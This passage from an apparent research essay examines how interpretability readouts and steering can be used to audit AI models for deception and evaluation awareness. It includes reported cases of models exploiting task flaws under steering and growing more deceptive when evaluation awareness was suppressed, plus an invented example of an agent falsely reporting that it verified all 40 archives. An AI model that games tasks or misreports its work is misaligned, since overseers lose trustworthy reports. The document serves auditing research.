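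Lindsey measured the cosine between the activations on the copied sentence and a vector for the word. In every Claude model tested, the average cosine was higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. In most models, the cosine stayed above the baseline for unrelated words even with the instruction not to think about the word, so mentioning the word probably has some effect too. Lindsey also tested whether a positive mention was enough, for example by adding "I often think about" or "I don't often think about" the word. The gap between the positive and negative versions of these prompts was much smaller or absent.

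A replication on the open model Gemma 3 27B added a third prompt that never mentions the word. It combined 50 words with 50 sentences and read the results with three instruments at about two thirds of the model's depth.

The first readout was the cosine with a concept vector. Lindsey's recipe takes the vector from the end of the prompt "Tell me about [word]". On Gemma, this vector barely separated unrelated texts from texts that were about the concept but didn't name it. The replication therefore took its main vectors from the word's own position in four short sentences, which worked better on that check. Telling the model to think about the word raised the cosine at nearly every token, but both conditions lay within one standard deviation of the cosines for 99 unrelated words. The cosine for "don't think" was barely above the cosine for "no mention".

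The effect was clear only in the paired differences, which compare the same word in the same sentence with and without the instruction. Subtraction removes whatever is peculiar to a word's vector, while the baseline spread includes it. An auditor with one transcript and no matched run can't do this subtraction, and would have seen nothing unusual in the raw cosine.

The second instrument was a set of SAE features chosen for each word. They fired with the instruction to think and almost never without it. But the automatic selection was too unreliable for summary figures. For example, one of the features chosen for "blood" was labeled "ancestry and lineage", which is another sense of the word.

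The third was a natural-language decoder, applied to 8 words and 16 sentences. GPT-4.1 scored each of the decoder's descriptions from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the word's concept.

| Instruction | Average score per token | Average of each sentence's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the word | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| No mention of the word | 0.04 | 0.2 |

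On average, having the word in the prompt accounts for about one of the 54 points. This may understate its effect, because an instruction not to think about a word could also suppress it. However, a monitor that flags a transcript based on its single highest-scoring token would sometimes respond to the mention alone.

All three instruments detect the same effect, but they measure nearly the same activations, so their agreement doesn't establish what the effect is. The readings peaked at tokens such as "the" and "of", where the concept word could come next. In "They watched the sunset", for instance, "blood" could come after "the" but not after "sunset". Part of what looks like thinking about blood may therefore be a stronger tendency to write "blood". In 712 of the 2,500 runs with the instruction to think about the concept, Gemma changed the sentence, usually by working the concept into it,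 and the analysis excluded those runs.

Lindsey found no obvious pattern in which tokens the signal peaked on in Claude. In the newer Claude models, the signal faded to baseline by the final layer, which is evidence against the model being about to write the word. For Gemma, the decoder wrote "crimson stain" more often than "blood", which suggests meaning beyond a single token, though a decoder could produce that phrase from the token alone. Copying sentences with no natural place for the word would be a more direct test.

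### What steering adds

None of these instruments can show that a representation affects what the model does. Steering can, but its effect may also come from words. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B, the share of concept vocabulary in the output went up with the strength of steering:

| Steering strength | Concept vocabulary (% of words) | Judged steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
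| None | 1.87 | – |
| 0.1 | 2.26 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99 | 1.35 |

Between the last two rows, the vocabulary grew by 41% but the score hardly changed. Across the 20 concept pairs, the rank correlation between the increase in vocabulary and the score was 0.36, which is compatible with no relationship given so few pairs. More concept words in the output are therefore poor evidence that steering has worked.

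Behaviour can also change with no change in vocabulary. Peiris points to Anthropic's finding that steering towards "desperate" made a model exploit flaws in its tasks more often, although its output showed no desperation. Steering away from "calm" had the same effect, but the output contained capital letters and interruptions. An auditor should therefore measure the action itself, such as whether the agent cheats on the test.

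Random directions of the same length are an essential control. Scherbakov and colleagues steered models against directions for harmful behaviour during jailbreak attacks. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered a score for harmful compliance from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions lowered it to 0.377, about a third of that drop. In Llama-3.1-8B, the concept directions lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201, and random directions lowered it only to 0.332.

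Good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. In AxBench, the probe detected concepts almost as well as the difference in means but had less than half the steering score. In a more extreme case, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two kinds of entity with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The difference in means also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

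Much of the perfect score may come from word identity. The length of the name's input embedding, which does not depend on context, was enough to classify 83% of the entities. The paper argues against a superficial explanation because an attention head could also distinguish obscure real entities from common ones. But obscure names are rarer words, so a detector of unfamiliar names would explain that result just as well.

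Failed steering is also hard to interpret. Two directions in the paper both detected invented entities almost perfectly, yet their cosine similarity was only 0.11. The model may use the information along a third, untested direction. A null result in an audit therefore leaves the tested direction without supporting evidence, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the concept.

The paper also compared its steering results with those from 10 directions built from irrelevant token pairs. An auditor can adapt this control by steering with a direction for the telltale word. If the direction for the word "lie" changes the agent's behaviour as much as the deception direction does, the result is little evidence about deception.

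### How system cards report their controls

Anthropic's system cards have included interventions since at least the 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which has separate sections on probing the model's representations of evaluation awareness and on inhibiting them, both in scenarios that tempt it to misbehave and in longer audits. For the version 4.7 card, Anthropic inhibited these representations with the same three vectors as in the Mythos Preview card, and deception rose more than it had in earlier models. This is the right type of evidence for a use claim, provided that control vectors of the same length don't produce a similar rise.

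The readings are harder to check. *White-Box Interpretability* describes a figure in the Mythos Preview card in which a feature for guilt and shame activates on terms like "dishonest" while the model proposes emptying files instead of deleting them. The feature may reflect how the model represents its own plan, or it may respond to the word "dishonest". Replacing that word and rerunning the model would help distinguish these explanations.

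The same card has no emotion readings for its concealment episodes, and Peiris notes that it also has no SAE features for the task failures, so readers can't compare the two readouts on either set of episodes. The newer cards rely more on decoders. In its more recent scoring, Anthropic looks for a link to a concrete choice, but cheema found no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changed behaviour.

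A card could make such findings much easier to assess by listing each reading alongside the reading on a matched transcript with the same telltale words, and each steering result alongside the range for random directions.

### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Word: certain words are present | A text search | The search finds nothing |
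| Topic: the text is about the concept | A readout that exceeds its control directions, passes a conflict test and stays high when the auditor rewrites this transcript without the telltale words | The reading falls to the ordinary range after the rewrite |
| Use: the concept figures in what the model does next | A higher reading than on a matched transcript with the same words but without the conduct, and an intervention that changes the conduct more than random and word directions do | The matched transcript reads the same, or the controls have as large an effect |

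The use claim doesn't depend on the topic claim, since an agent can deceive someone in a transcript that never discusses deception. Any instrument in the comparison can provide a reading, but word lists and decoder descriptions are best used to generate hypotheses. When they suggest a concept, the auditor can build a direction for it and run the tests on that direction.

### An invented audit file

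Suppose an AI agent has to verify 40 backup archives. Its log contains 40 verification commands, but three repeat earlier checks, so it has verified only 37 archives. It then reports, "All 40 archives verified." The log can't show whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

The auditor applies a deception direction that passed its conflict test with an AUROC of 0.74. Only 1% of ordinary agent transcripts have a reading above 5. The reading peaks twice in the transcript being audited, and the auditor reruns the model on two edited versions of the transcript to find out why.

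| Version | At the file name "fake_customers" | At the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| "fake" replaced with "sample" | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| The three repeated commands corrected | 7.0 | 3.3 |

The first peak supports only the word claim. It disappears along with "fake" and doesn't respond to whether the agent did its job.

The second peak remains without the word "fake", so that word can't explain it. Correcting three archive numbers lowers the reading from 5.8 to 3.3 but hardly changes what the text is about, so topic doesn't explain the peak either. Although the final sentence is identical in both versions, something in the activations distinguishes the false report from the true one.

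To test the use claim, the auditor goes back to the point just before the report and samples 100 continuations under each condition. Without intervention, the agent reports 40 verified archives in 62 of the 100 continuations. It does so in 58 when the deception direction is removed, in 60 when the direction for "fake" is removed, and in 55 to 66 when any one of 20 random directions is removed. Removing the deception direction has no more effect than removing the controls, although with 100 samples per condition the test could reliably detect only a drop of about 20 points or more.

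The report is false, and the model's activations differ between false and true reports with the same wording, but the evidence in the file doesn't establish deception. The auditor should record the false report as a finding based on the log alone and leave open whether the model uses the difference in activations.

The direction may be responding to the repeated archive numbers, or to any mismatch in the log, rather than to the false report. The auditor can test this with one more edit, keeping the faulty log but changing the report to "37 of 40 archives verified". If the reading stays near 5.8, the direction is responding to the log. If it falls to about 3.3, the reading depends on the false report, and a larger intervention experiment is worth running.
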